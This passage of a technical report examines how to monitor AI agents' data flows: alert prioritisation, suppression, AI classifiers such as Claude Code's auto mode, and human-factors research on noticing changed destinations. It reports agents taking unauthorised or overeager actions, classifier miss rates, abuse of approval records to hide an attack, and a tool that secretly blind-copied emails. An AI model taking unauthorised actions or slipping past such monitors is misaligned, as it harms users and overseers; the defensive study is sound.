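| No | Sensitive | Familiar | No | Medium | An agent emails payroll data to a regular client |
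| No | Sensitive | Familiar | Yes | Low | A customer list moves between two approved company folders |
| No | Not sensitive | New | Either | Low | An agent uploads a published brochure to an unknown site |
| No | Not sensitive | Familiar | Either | Record only | An agent sends the brochure to a regular client |
| Yes | Any | Any | Either | Record only | Prompts start passing through a gateway that the administrators announced |

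A high-priority event should reach somebody who can act on it at once, while a medium one can wait until later that day. Low-priority events can go into a list that someone reads weekly. An event marked "record only" goes into the log without an alert.

Passwords, keys, personal data and confidential documents count as sensitive. Treating unclassified data as sensitive is the safe choice, though it would put many events in the upper rows at companies that classify very little. A destination is "new" when the recipient or account is new, regardless of the host. Intermediaries also count as destinations.

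Companies can rarely undo a transfer to an outsider, who may have copied the data before anyone asks for it to be deleted. A leaked password or key is a partial exception because the company can replace it, though it can't undo what the recipient has already done with it. Companies are better off if the check runs before the data leaves. For instance, a changed tool definition has not moved any data yet. The host can rate the change by the most sensitive data the tool handles and the destinations the change would open up. An email tool that gains an optional copy recipient would rank as medium, because the host can still hold the tool back.

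The last row removes more alerts than any other but is also the easiest to abuse. Someone who can enter a false change in the company's records can suppress the alert about their own attack. A person, not the agent, should therefore create the record before the event, and it should name the exact destination or version.

An approved change should silence an alert only if it explains the effect that the alert reports. If a company had authorised the update to version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, that would explain why the installed code had changed, but not why emails now had an additional recipient. A system that let the approved update silence both alerts would have hidden the theft.

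The recommended split of 80%, 15% and 5% is a rough check on the assigned priorities. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, a large share of top-priority alarms means either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that the priorities are wrong. If a third of a company's data-flow alerts were high priority, wrong priorities would be the more likely explanation, and the company might start by checking how it labels its data.

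### Grouping and suppression

Many alerts can have a single cause. When a company moves 500 developers to a new gateway without recording the change, a system that monitors each machine will raise 500 alerts about one decision. Grouping combines them into one alert with a count. A tool that copies 50 emails a day to the same unknown address should also produce one alert that keeps count of the messages. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a related fault in plants, where a cause and its effects each raise an alarm with a similar priority, and the operator has to work out which came first.

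Alerts need to be grouped by exact criteria. If 499 machines switch to the company's gateway and one switches to an address that differs by a single letter, a rule that groups all "base URL changed" events within an hour will hide the one that matters. Grouping by the exact new address produces two alerts, one for the 499 machines and one for the remaining machine.

Some alerts switch on and off repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. An agent that alternates between two approved addresses for the same service could cause this if the baseline held only the last address used. Industrial plants reduce chattering with short delays and with deadbands, which keep a reading from triggering the alarm again until it has moved far enough back to normal. For data flows, the equivalent of a deadband is a baseline that contains both addresses. Delaying an alert is riskier because data can leave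 in the meantime.

Suppression stops an alert from reaching the operator even though its condition is true. In a plant, an operator can "shelve" an alarm that has become a nuisance, and it returns automatically after a set time. Similarly, an administrator could silence alerts about one tool for two hours during a planned migration. IEC's standard includes requirements for recording and displaying shelved alarms, and its chapter on monitoring covers unauthorised suppression.

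Permission settings for AI agents often have no such time limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Each rule may have been reasonable when the user wrote it, but it keeps suppressing prompts until they remove it, even for projects and tools that did not exist at the time.

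### An AI model as the filter

Rules can match addresses and hashes, but they can't easily judge whether sending a particular file to a particular place fits what the user asked for. A language model can attempt this, either by checking tool calls before they run or by triaging alerts (deciding whether to pass each one on or close it). Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used example of the first approach, in which a second model decides on actions that would otherwise prompt the user for approval.

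Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in which fixed rules first let through actions they class as safe. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviews the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reviews only the actions the first flagged, and reasons about each one before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included this text in tests, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly asked for. The same precaution would make sense for a model that triages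 alerts. It should get the destination, the recorded change and the type of data, and as little text as possible from the system under suspicion.

The company tested the complete system on three sets of actions:

| | Size | Origin | Error after first stage | Error after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | Anthropic employees' real work | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
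| Overeager actions | 52 | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later | 6.6% misses | 17% misses |
| Attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Generated for the test | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the share of dangerous actions missed in both sets. At the final error rates for attempts to send data out, a dangerous action was about 236 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one, compared with 12 times after the first stage alone. That is a good trade by Bayes' rule, but if ten of the million daily tool calls were wrong, the same error rates would still produce about 4,000 false blocks and nine correct ones.

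Auto mode handles this by reporting the block to the agent instead of a person. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The system stops the agent and turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. This approach depends on the block preventing the harm, and it would not suit a check that discovers a wrong destination after the data has been sent.

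The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" is uncertain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so chance alone would allow a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, and overeager actions that nobody refused or flagged could be easier or harder to catch. Because the classifier judges only tool calls, it would also have missed the blind copy in postmark-mcp.

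### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode on ambiguous requests, using a benchmark called AmPermBench. The benchmark has 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts vary in how precisely they name the target, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each prompt, fixed rules determine which items the user has authorised the agent to touch.

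The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of them unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%. Some actions never reached the classifier. It evaluated 91 of the unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it evaluated.

The gap between 17% and 81% comes largely from the choice of actions. Anthropic's 52 cases arose by accident in everyday work. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, such as two jobs with nearly identical names, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had permitted, not just recognise a risky command. The 81% also includes actions that the classifier had no chance to stop. Ji and colleagues say that the figures are not directly comparable and that theirs do not contradict Anthropic's.

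A miss rate therefore depends on both the detector and the test set. The number of bad actions in the set doesn't affect it much, but their difficulty does. Across AmPermBench as a whole, auto mode blocked 19.0% of unauthorised actions and 19.8% of authorised ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. But the results varied widely between tasks. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of unauthorised actions and 11% of authorised ones, so a block was fairly informative.

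In the same experiment, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. This small gain comes from a stress test of one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated environment. AmPermBench also left out data theft and planted instructions, so its miss rate can't be assumed to hold for data sent to the wrong destination. Anthropic's 5.7% is more relevant, but it comes from attempts that Anthropic generated itself. A company that wants to know how such a filter would handle its own data flows has to test it on them.

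### Where to put the model, and how to check it

A model that triages alerts works best when other rules have already limited which events raise alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that it performs as auto mode's second stage did on attempts to send data out, keeping 96% of the true alerts and about 5% of the false ones. Of the 10,000 alerts from the check on every tool call, it would pass on about 480, and fewer than nine of those would be true. Of the alerts on first-seen destinations, it would pass on fewer than two a day, and about 95% of those would be true. Both results assume that the triage model's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which is optimistic because the two may well misjudge the same events.

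In the second case, the model would close a true alert about once every two weeks. An operator who investigates the remaining alerts learns which were hits and which were false alarms, but misses stay in the log, indistinguishable from correct rejections. The company could see its positive predictive value improve month after month while the filter discarded more and more real problems.

A person needs to review a sample of the events the filters have removed. They should judge each event from the original records, preferably before seeing the filter's decision, so that they don't simply agree with it. The sampling has to continue because tools change and attackers adapt to filters, as the simulated attacker did in Liu and colleagues' allowlist test.

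A simple random sample of all silent events would be nearly useless. In the worked example, about 990,000 tool calls a day raise no alert, and one of them is wrong. A reviewer who checked 300 of these calls and found nothing could conclude only that probably fewer than 1% were wrong, which would still allow almost 10,000 wrong calls a day. Reviewers learn much more from the smaller groups of events where a filter overruled a warning, such as alerts that the triage model closed or events that matched an authorised change. For alerts about first-seen destinations, the model would close only about two a day, so a person could read them all.

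This still leaves out events that never raised an alert. A company can estimate what share of events the detector catches by planting test events, such as sending a harmless dummy file to a new address that it controls, and counting how many the detector reports. The estimate covers only the kinds of event that the company thought to plant.

Ji and colleagues used sampling to check their own automated judge. Claude Opus labelled each of the 253 actions as authorised or not, and a person independently labelled a random 50 of them. The two agreed on 44 (88%), which is consistent with a true agreement rate between about 76% and 94%. Three of the six disagreements concerned actions with no clear target, for which the correct label was itself uncertain. In the other three, the target was authorised but the labels differed on whether the method made the action unsafe. A more accurate model would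 not have settled those cases, because the researchers' definition left them open.

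## Making a change visible on the screen

An operator can miss a change even when it passes every filter and appears on the screen. Passive indicators, which show a state without requiring a response, are the easiest to miss, though designers like them because they don't interrupt anyone. If a host had displayed the foreign address in the eBay experiment, the operator might still have missed it if they were looking elsewhere or busy with another task.

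### Why people miss what is in front of them

People see fine detail only around the point they are looking at, even though they feel that they see the whole screen at once. They usually notice a change elsewhere because of the flicker or movement it makes. If something masks that signal, they can miss even a large change, an effect psychologists call change blindness. In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) showed people a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, with a brief blank in between. People often needed many alternations to find the difference, but without the blank they found it almost at once.

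Software often produces similar blanks. When a page reloads, a panel redraws, or the user returns from another window, the destination line may contain a different address.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible while attending to something else, and it can happen even when no blank screen interrupts the view. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in Our Midst*, asked viewers to count the passes between basketball players in a short film. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. Someone checking the wording of an invoice email could similarly miss something else on the screen.

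Under heavy load, people may also concentrate on one source of information and neglect the rest, which is called attentional tunnelling. An early demonstration involved head-up displays, which project flight data onto glass in front of pilots so they can read it while looking outside. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) describes a 1980 experiment by Fischer, Haines and Price in which pilots using such a display were more likely to miss an unexpected obstruction on the runway. Fischer and colleagues did not test the difference statistically, but a later analysis of several studies confirmed it. Pilots can therefore miss an object directly behind the figures they are reading, so putting a warning in an operator's line of sight does not ensure that the operator will notice it.

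### Where people look

The SEEV model, developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues, estimates how likely a person is to look at a particular area of a display. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA program that simulates people at work. They write it as a weighted sum:

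P = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The capital letters describe the display, and the small letters are weights that determine how much each property counts.

- **Salience (S)** is how strongly an event draws attention without being looked for. The NASA program scores it from 1, for a change that adds no brightness, to 4, for repeated flashing.
- **Effort (EF)** is the work of moving the eyes or head to the area. The program takes the angle from the current point of gaze and divides it by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
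- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often the person expects something to change there, from 0 to 1.
- **Value (V)** is how much the area matters to the person's tasks. The program multiplies the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it and adds up the results.

Suppose a user on a large monitor is about to send an email that an agent drafted, and the destination has changed. The host could show the new address either in a grey status line at the far edge of the window or beside the send button. The scores here are invented. For this user, writing a good email has an importance of 0.8 and checking where data goes has an importance of 0.2. The status line matters only to the second task, so its value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The area beside the button matters to both, so its value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Salience has a weight of 0.25 to bring it onto the same scale as the other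 terms, and the remaining weights are 1.

| | Grey status line | Beside the send button |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (text changes, no added brightness) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effort (27 degrees away, or 4.5) | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Expectancy (none, or low) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Value | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Score | 0.15 | 1.13 |

The scores only rank the two places; they can exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities. The new address is equally inconspicuous in both, so the scores differ only because of the other three terms. If the status line flashed, its salience term would rise to 1.00 and its score to 0.90, still below that of plain text beside the button. With a salience weight above about a third, the flashing line would score higher. Real weights would have to come from tracking users' eyes. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens make the general point in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that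 salience alone does not guarantee that people will notice an alert, because their tasks and the rest of the display also matter.

### From looking to noticing

SEEV describes routine looking. An extension called N-SEEV, where the N stands for "noticing", estimates how often people miss an unexpected event:

1. A simulated eye moves around the display twice a second, following the SEEV scores.
2. An event appears somewhere, with its own salience, expectancy and value.
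3. The program measures how long the eye takes to land on the event.
4. If this takes more than 7.5 seconds, the program counts a miss.
5. It repeats the run, typically 1,000 times, and calculates the share of misses.

In a cruder version of the model, the eye makes 15 glances in 7.5 seconds and a share q of glances goes to the status line, so the chance that none of them lands there is (1 − q)¹⁵. The operator misses the change 86% of the time if q is 1%, 46% if it is 5%, and about 4% if it is 20%. The full model gives lower miss rates for a conspicuous event because the event itself attracts the eye.

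To test N-SEEV, Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on. On average, pilots missed 32% of these events. When the event was outside the window, they missed 50% of those that were the first surprise of the experiment and 23% of later ones. They missed 55% of the first surprises outside when they flew with a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a path to follow, and 33% without it. This is another case of attentional tunnelling, caused by a display that makes the main task easier.

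Across six conditions, the predicted and actual miss rates had a correlation of 0.73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the actual rate, and four were within seven. This support is limited, because with only six data points a standard 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.2 to 0.97. Wickens and colleagues also acknowledge that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it gave the best fit to data that included these results.

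The effect of location is particularly uncertain. In the journal article, pilots missed 29% of events outside the window and 39% of those in the cockpit. A conference version of the analysis, *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), gives the opposite result, with 55% missed outside the window and 19% in the cockpit.

The model is more useful for comparing layouts than for forecasting an exact miss rate. In one of the conference paper's simulations, a pilot had to monitor a special display while landing close to another aircraft. The model predicted that the pilot would miss 29% of surprising, inconspicuous events on that display but 58% of those on the engine display. In the journal article, it predicted that a pilot also handling an engine failure would miss 83% of surprising events outside, up from 52%. An operator fixing a broken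 build while an agent works in another window may be in a similar state.

### Mode changes in the cockpit

An autopilot's mode determines what it does, such as hold an altitude or follow a descent path. Pilots read the current mode from a line of short text labels called the flight mode annunciator. The autopilot can change mode without a command from the pilots, and the aircraft may fly exactly as before for a while. Such a change is the closest older parallel to a silent event. On many Boeing aircraft, a thin green box appears around the new mode's label for about ten seconds.

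Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty experienced airline pilots to study how they monitor these labels. The pilots flew a one-hour flight in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with several events that tested their understanding of the automation. They looked at basic values such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode labels, and they frequently failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes. SEEV accounts for this fairly well. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) report a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and where the pilots looked.

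In one study, some pilots looked at a mode label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this study as evidence that looking at an indication doesn't guarantee awareness of it. An operator could likewise read the web address "api.example-relay.com" without realising that every prompt now passes through a stranger's machine.

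Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004) examined the green box in a simpler laboratory set-up. They varied the display's clutter, its layout and the salience of the box, and found that the box attracted less attention when nearby elements had a similar colour or were moving. N-SEEV reproduced the differences between their conditions with a correlation above 0.95, but only after Wickens and colleagues had adjusted its settings to fit these data, so the correlation is not evidence that the model could have predicted the results.

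One alternative is to mark both the mode label and the value the autopilot is controlling. In *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019), 20 participants used a display that drew a green border around the speed, altitude or heading when a mode change affected it. The researchers concluded from eye measurements and ratings of mental demand that the border improved awareness of the situation, though these measures are less direct than a count of missed changes. An AI agent's display could similarly mark the recipient's address, which the user cares about, as well as a label such as "gateway: custom".

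*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) reports how often people missed alerts of five different designs. The 30 participants were specialists from the French civil aviation research centre, most of them engineers. They guided one aircraft along a route on a large screen. From time to time, an alert appeared on another aircraft at least 15 degrees away, and they had to click on it. Each design appeared 240 times.

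| Design | Missed | Accuracy in the guiding task |
|---|---|---|
| Static orange-red text | 20 (8.3%) | Higher |
| Blinking coloured text | 21 (8.8%) | Higher |
| Coloured text with yellow arrowheads pulsing around the label | 0 | Higher |
| Rings closing in on the aircraft | 0 | Lower |
| Rest of the screen darkens and the aircraft shakes | 0 | Lower |

French controllers already used both text designs, the static one for warnings and the blinking one for possible collisions. Blinking made no measurable difference to how often people missed the text. The rings and the darkened screen were impossible to overlook, but they hurt performance on the main task, although the difference between the rings and static text could be due to chance. Imbert and colleagues therefore preferred the pulsing arrowheads. These differed from the blinking text in colour and size as well as movement, so the experiment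 can't show how much of the improvement came from movement alone.

The conditions also made the alerts unusually easy to notice. Participants knew that alerts would appear, received one about every 30 seconds, and were told to prioritize them over the guiding task. They still missed about one in twelve text alerts. Someone whose screen shows a changed destination once every few months, with no warning that one is coming, would probably miss a much larger share.

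### Browser signs and webcam lights

Browsers have long used small signs to show whether a connection is secure and who runs a website. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested whether bank customers would notice when these signs disappeared. When they removed the signs of a secure connection from an online banking login, every participant still entered their password. They then removed a picture that each customer had chosen in advance and that the bank displayed to prove the site was genuine. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords. A notice in place of the picture said that the bank was upgrading the feature, so some participants may have noticed the picture was missing and accepted this excuse, which an attacker could also use.

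*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test in Chrome. At the time, Chrome displayed a company's legal name beside the web address if its website had passed a stricter identity check. The researchers hid the name from some users during their normal browsing, and most measures of behaviour stayed the same. They also tested 14 variations of identity signs and web addresses in surveys, and none significantly improved people's understanding of who ran a login page. The sites in the browsing test were genuine, so users who carried on were not harmed, but the name would have been missing in the same way on a fake site.

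In both studies, users had to notice that something was missing. They would have to do the same if a host displayed a green "approved route" label and removed it when the route changed. It would be safer to keep the normal state plain and add a visible mark when something changes.

A webcam light comes on when the camera starts recording. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) found that 45% of participants working on the computer noticed the light, compared with only 5% of those doing a paper task in front of it. The researchers then designed an on-screen indicator, and the shares rose to 93% and 59%.

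Phones now display a coloured dot or icon at the top of the screen while an app uses the camera or microphone. Like the improved webcam indicator, it is on the screen the user is looking at. But it is small, sits at the edge and appears during every ordinary call, so the 93% figure may not apply to it. A mark that appears for every tool call would have the same weakness, because the operator couldn't tell from it whether the destination was new.

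### Watching an agent at work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people supervise an agent that uses websites for them. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, and several in the study concerned data, such as a pre-ticked box allowing data sharing. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent on eight others by watching recordings. They could pause a recording or reject the agent's actions. One panel showed the agent's plan in text, and another showed the web page as the agent used it.

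The split screen caused problems. Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Others looked only at the item or browser tab the agent had picked and missed manipulation elsewhere. When asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, participants answered "no" in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone.

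Even so, they avoided more of the traps. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but their detailed results show an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. About eleven people did each task in each condition, so one or two people could account for some of these differences.

The improvement may also owe more to the agent than to its supervisors. In an earlier test without supervision, the same agent avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervised results divide along the same line:

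| What the agent did without supervision | Tasks | Participants who avoided the trap alone | Participants who avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the trap | 11 | 70% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
| Stopped to ask the user | 5 | 20% to 46% | 25% to 82% |

Supervised participants did best where the agent needed no help and worst on the five tasks where it left the decision to them. They still improved on four of those five, perhaps because the agent's question made them look. In the task with a pre-ticked box, the share who avoided the trap rose from 33% to 80%. But when a site falsely implied that they had to register, the share fell from 40% to 25%. Many people consider registration normal, and asking them about it at the right moment doesn't help if they see nothing wrong with registering.

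A silent change is harder to spot than most of these traps because the web page or conversation may contain no trace of it. Watching every step an agent takes is therefore a poor substitute for a display that highlights the change.

### Designing the mark

Tang and colleagues tested only one layout, and the other experiments involved aircraft, browsers and webcams. Designers must therefore extrapolate from this work when deciding how to mark a changed destination in an agent's interface. Position, motion, persistence, colour and sound are all untested for this purpose.

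Position has the most support, from the SEEV model and from the difference between the webcam light and the on-screen indicator. If the operator has to press a button to send or approve something, the changed destination should appear beside that button. When an agent sends messages without asking, the nearest equivalent is the line that reports the tool call. A separate security panel would split the operator's attention, as the two panels did in the study by Tang and colleagues. They propose highlights within the page and a compact timeline of the agent's status, but they did not test either.

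Motion can draw the eye from elsewhere on the screen. Judging by the air traffic results, a small movement around the changed item works better than blinking text or an effect that takes over the whole display. An agent's interface could pulse an outline around the new address for a few seconds. But agent interfaces are already full of movement, as answers appear word by word and lists of steps scroll past. The work on the green box suggests that this other movement would make the outline less noticeable. A designer could pause it while the outline pulses, though this would somewhat disrupt the user's reading.

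The mark should stay after the motion stops. In the simple version of N-SEEV, an operator who directs 1% of glances to the right place has an 82% chance of missing a mark that disappears after ten seconds, as the green box does. If the mark stays for a minute, the chance falls to 30%. A longer-lasting mark helps only if it still looks like a change when the operator sees it. A new address in ordinary text looks no different from an old one, so the host should keep the previous address next to it until the operator has acknowledged the change. A mark that never goes away is also a problem, because people stop responding to messages they see repeatedly.

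Colour helps people find a mark once they are looking in the right area, but colour alone did poorly in the air traffic test. Imbert and colleagues note that people see yellow better than red at the edge of vision. However, a yellow outline would not stand out in an interface that already uses yellow for warnings about code. The mark also needs a shape or a word, because some operators can't easily tell red from green.

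Sound is the only one of these features that can reach someone who isn't looking at the screen, and people often give an agent a long task and turn to something else. Even the improved webcam indicator went unnoticed by 41% of people working on paper. But Imbert and colleagues cite evidence that minor audible warnings can harm performance on high-priority tasks. It makes sense to reserve sound for high-priority events, and to have another way of reaching people who have muted their computers.

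A company could test a design with the method used in the flight simulators. Participants would do realistic work with an agent, and the data's destination would change without warning. The researchers would count how many people noticed before the data left. Each participant could provide only one fair result, because the first surprise makes people more alert to the next. With 100 participants, the measured miss rate would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish between a grey status line that most people miss and a mark beside the send button that most people see.

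## What the alert should say

Making an alert brighter or placing it better doesn't help an operator who has noticed it but misunderstands it or doesn't know how to respond. For example, a user who sees a new address after "Bcc" may not know what a blind copy is, may assume that a colleague added the address, or may want to stop the email without knowing how.

### From noticing to acting

Research on safety labels and signs treats a warning as a message that has to get through several stages. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, in which a source sends the warning through a channel to a receiver. The receiver has to pay attention to the warning, understand it, hold beliefs and attitudes that fit it, and feel motivated before their behaviour changes.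 Conzola and Wogalter (2001) divide attention into two parts, first turning to the warning and then staying with it long enough to take in the information.

Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, adapted the model to computer security and added two ways a warning can fail. People may be unable to do what the warning asks, and an attacker or a technical fault may interfere with the warning. She meant the framework as a checklist, since people can skip or repeat steps.

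For a data-flow alert, the stages reduce to four:

| Step | What the operator has to do | How it could fail for an added recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Look at the alert and read it | The user reads the headline and presses the nearest button |
| Understanding | Work out what happened and what it could lead to | The user takes "Bcc" for a technical setting |
| Believing | Accept that the alert is accurate and matters | The last ten alerts were about colleagues' addresses, so the user assumes this one is too |
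| Acting | Want to respond, know how, and be able to | Only an administrator can stop the tool, and the user doesn't know whom to call |

False alarms cause problems mainly at the third step. Cranor notes that users take an indicator less seriously once it has been wrong, and that experts may convince themselves that a correct warning is mistaken. A designer who sees only that users dismissed an alert can't tell which step failed. Even a correct response doesn't prove that the user understood the warning, as an experiment with Chrome's security warnings found.

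### Chrome's warnings

Browsers interrupt the user with a warning when they can't confirm a website's identity or when the encryption is too weak. The cause may be an attacker on the network intercepting the connection, but often the website is just set up badly. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's warning. (SSL is an older name for the encryption that protects web connections.) They wanted users to understand where the threat came from (the network, not the website), which data was at risk, and how likely a false alarm was. They wanted users who didn't understand the warning to turn back anyway.

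The old text said the certificate was "issued by an entity that is not trusted" by the computer's operating system. The new text had the headline "Your connection is not private" and said that attackers might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The new text scored at a school grade level of 6.6 on a readability formula, down from 11.0.

To test understanding, the researchers collected 7,537 survey answers about the texts of five browser warnings. They asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware or might have the email read by a hacker, which is the correct answer. With the new text 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text, but guessing would have given 50%. Asked what a hacker might see on a bank's website, only 18% picked bank statements with either text, and most chose "all of the above".

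They then showed different combinations of text and design to users of Chrome's pre-release versions for a month:

| Text | Design | Warnings after which the user turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design had a bright blue button for going back and hid the link for continuing until the user clicked "Advanced". Changing the text alone made a difference of 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance, while adding the grey design made a difference of 26 points. After Google released it to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't be the whole explanation. Felt and colleagues didn't test the old text in the new design, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the wording helped at all once the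 design had changed.

A prominent "Block" button would probably also make operators block more changed destinations, but it would push them to block the bookkeeper's address as well as the stranger's. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so the 58.3% measures how cautious people were, not how often they decided correctly. Leaving a web page usually does little harm, whereas a company that blocks its own invoices gets paid late.

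Understanding a warning helps people distinguish between cases. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) describes a 2008 survey of 400 browser users by Sunshine and colleagues. Those who understood the warnings were more likely to heed one about a website whose name did not match its certificate, but they considered an expired certificate a low risk. Its review of earlier research also reports that users of major browsers have become more likely to heed warnings over the years, while their comprehension has stayed low.

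Chrome's text was difficult to write partly because it had to be short, simple and specific for every user and every website. Felt and colleagues chose to make it short and simple. A data-flow alert can avoid some of this conflict because the software can often identify the exact address and file. For example, "invoice 2217" is both shorter and more specific than "your information".

### Changed keys in Signal

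Messaging apps such as Signal already alert people to a change that leaves their conversations looking normal. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. It fetches the code for encrypting messages to each contact, called the contact's public key, from a central server. If the server supplied an attacker's key instead, the attacker could read the messages and pass them on to the recipient. Signal therefore tells users when a contact's key changes, and two people can compare keys in person or by phone to rule out an attack. Most of these alerts have a harmless cause, and Signal's *What is a safety number?* lists a new phone or a reinstalled app as the most common.

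Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, staged such an attack on 28 computer science students. The students exchanged messages with a contact called Bob, whom a researcher played, and the attack then replaced Bob's key. Nearly everyone got through the first steps, but few got through the last:

| Step | Participants out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Noticed that something was wrong | 28 |
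| Read the message about the new key | 24 |
| Opened the page for comparing keys | 20 |
| Compared the keys correctly | 7 |
| Compared them correctly and suspected an attack | 3 |

Participants easily noticed the problem because the changed key stopped messages from being delivered. But the comparison page displayed two long keys without explaining what to do with them. When participants compared the keys and found a mismatch, the app didn't tell them what it meant or what to do next. One said, "Well great, and now what?"

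Thirteen participants wrongly believed that they had verified Bob. Six of them thought they had done so by accepting the new key, which was what the attacker needed. Participants had more help than most users get, because the instructions briefly explained Signal and mentioned that they could call Bob into the room. In a pilot, the researchers asked six people to verify their contact without this help, and none managed to compare keys.

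Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019), in *Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates*, looked for the causes in the app's design. Signal reported a changed key in one of three ways, depending on what the user had done before: it refused to deliver a message, blocked the next message with a dialog, or added a line to the conversation. Two of the dialogs had almost the same text but different buttons. Users could not tell from the term "safety number", Signal's name for the comparison code, what a change in it meant. Pressing "Accept" on one failed message also resent all the others, but the dialog did not mention this.

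The researchers tested these notifications on 45 pairs of people, then redesigned them and tested again. More people understood the new versions, and more compared keys. Some still decided that comparing keys was not worth the trouble, which Wu, Gatrell and colleagues regard as a legitimate choice if the person understands the risk. That view is reasonable for a private chat about nothing sensitive, but it is harder to apply to a company's invoices, because an employee who accepts the risk also accepts it for the client.

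### Reviewing what an agent did

AI agents usually account for their work with a trace, a list of the steps they took and their reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies that tested whether people could find errors with the help of such traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft Research's interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

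In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to calculate the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The estimate appeared in the traces, but participants described these as long and repetitive, and many checked only the final result.

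Participants in the second study, eight of whom had also taken part in the first, judged finished answers using one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's process, a text description of the answer with links to screenshots, or a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. They caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification, compared with about six and a half with the others.

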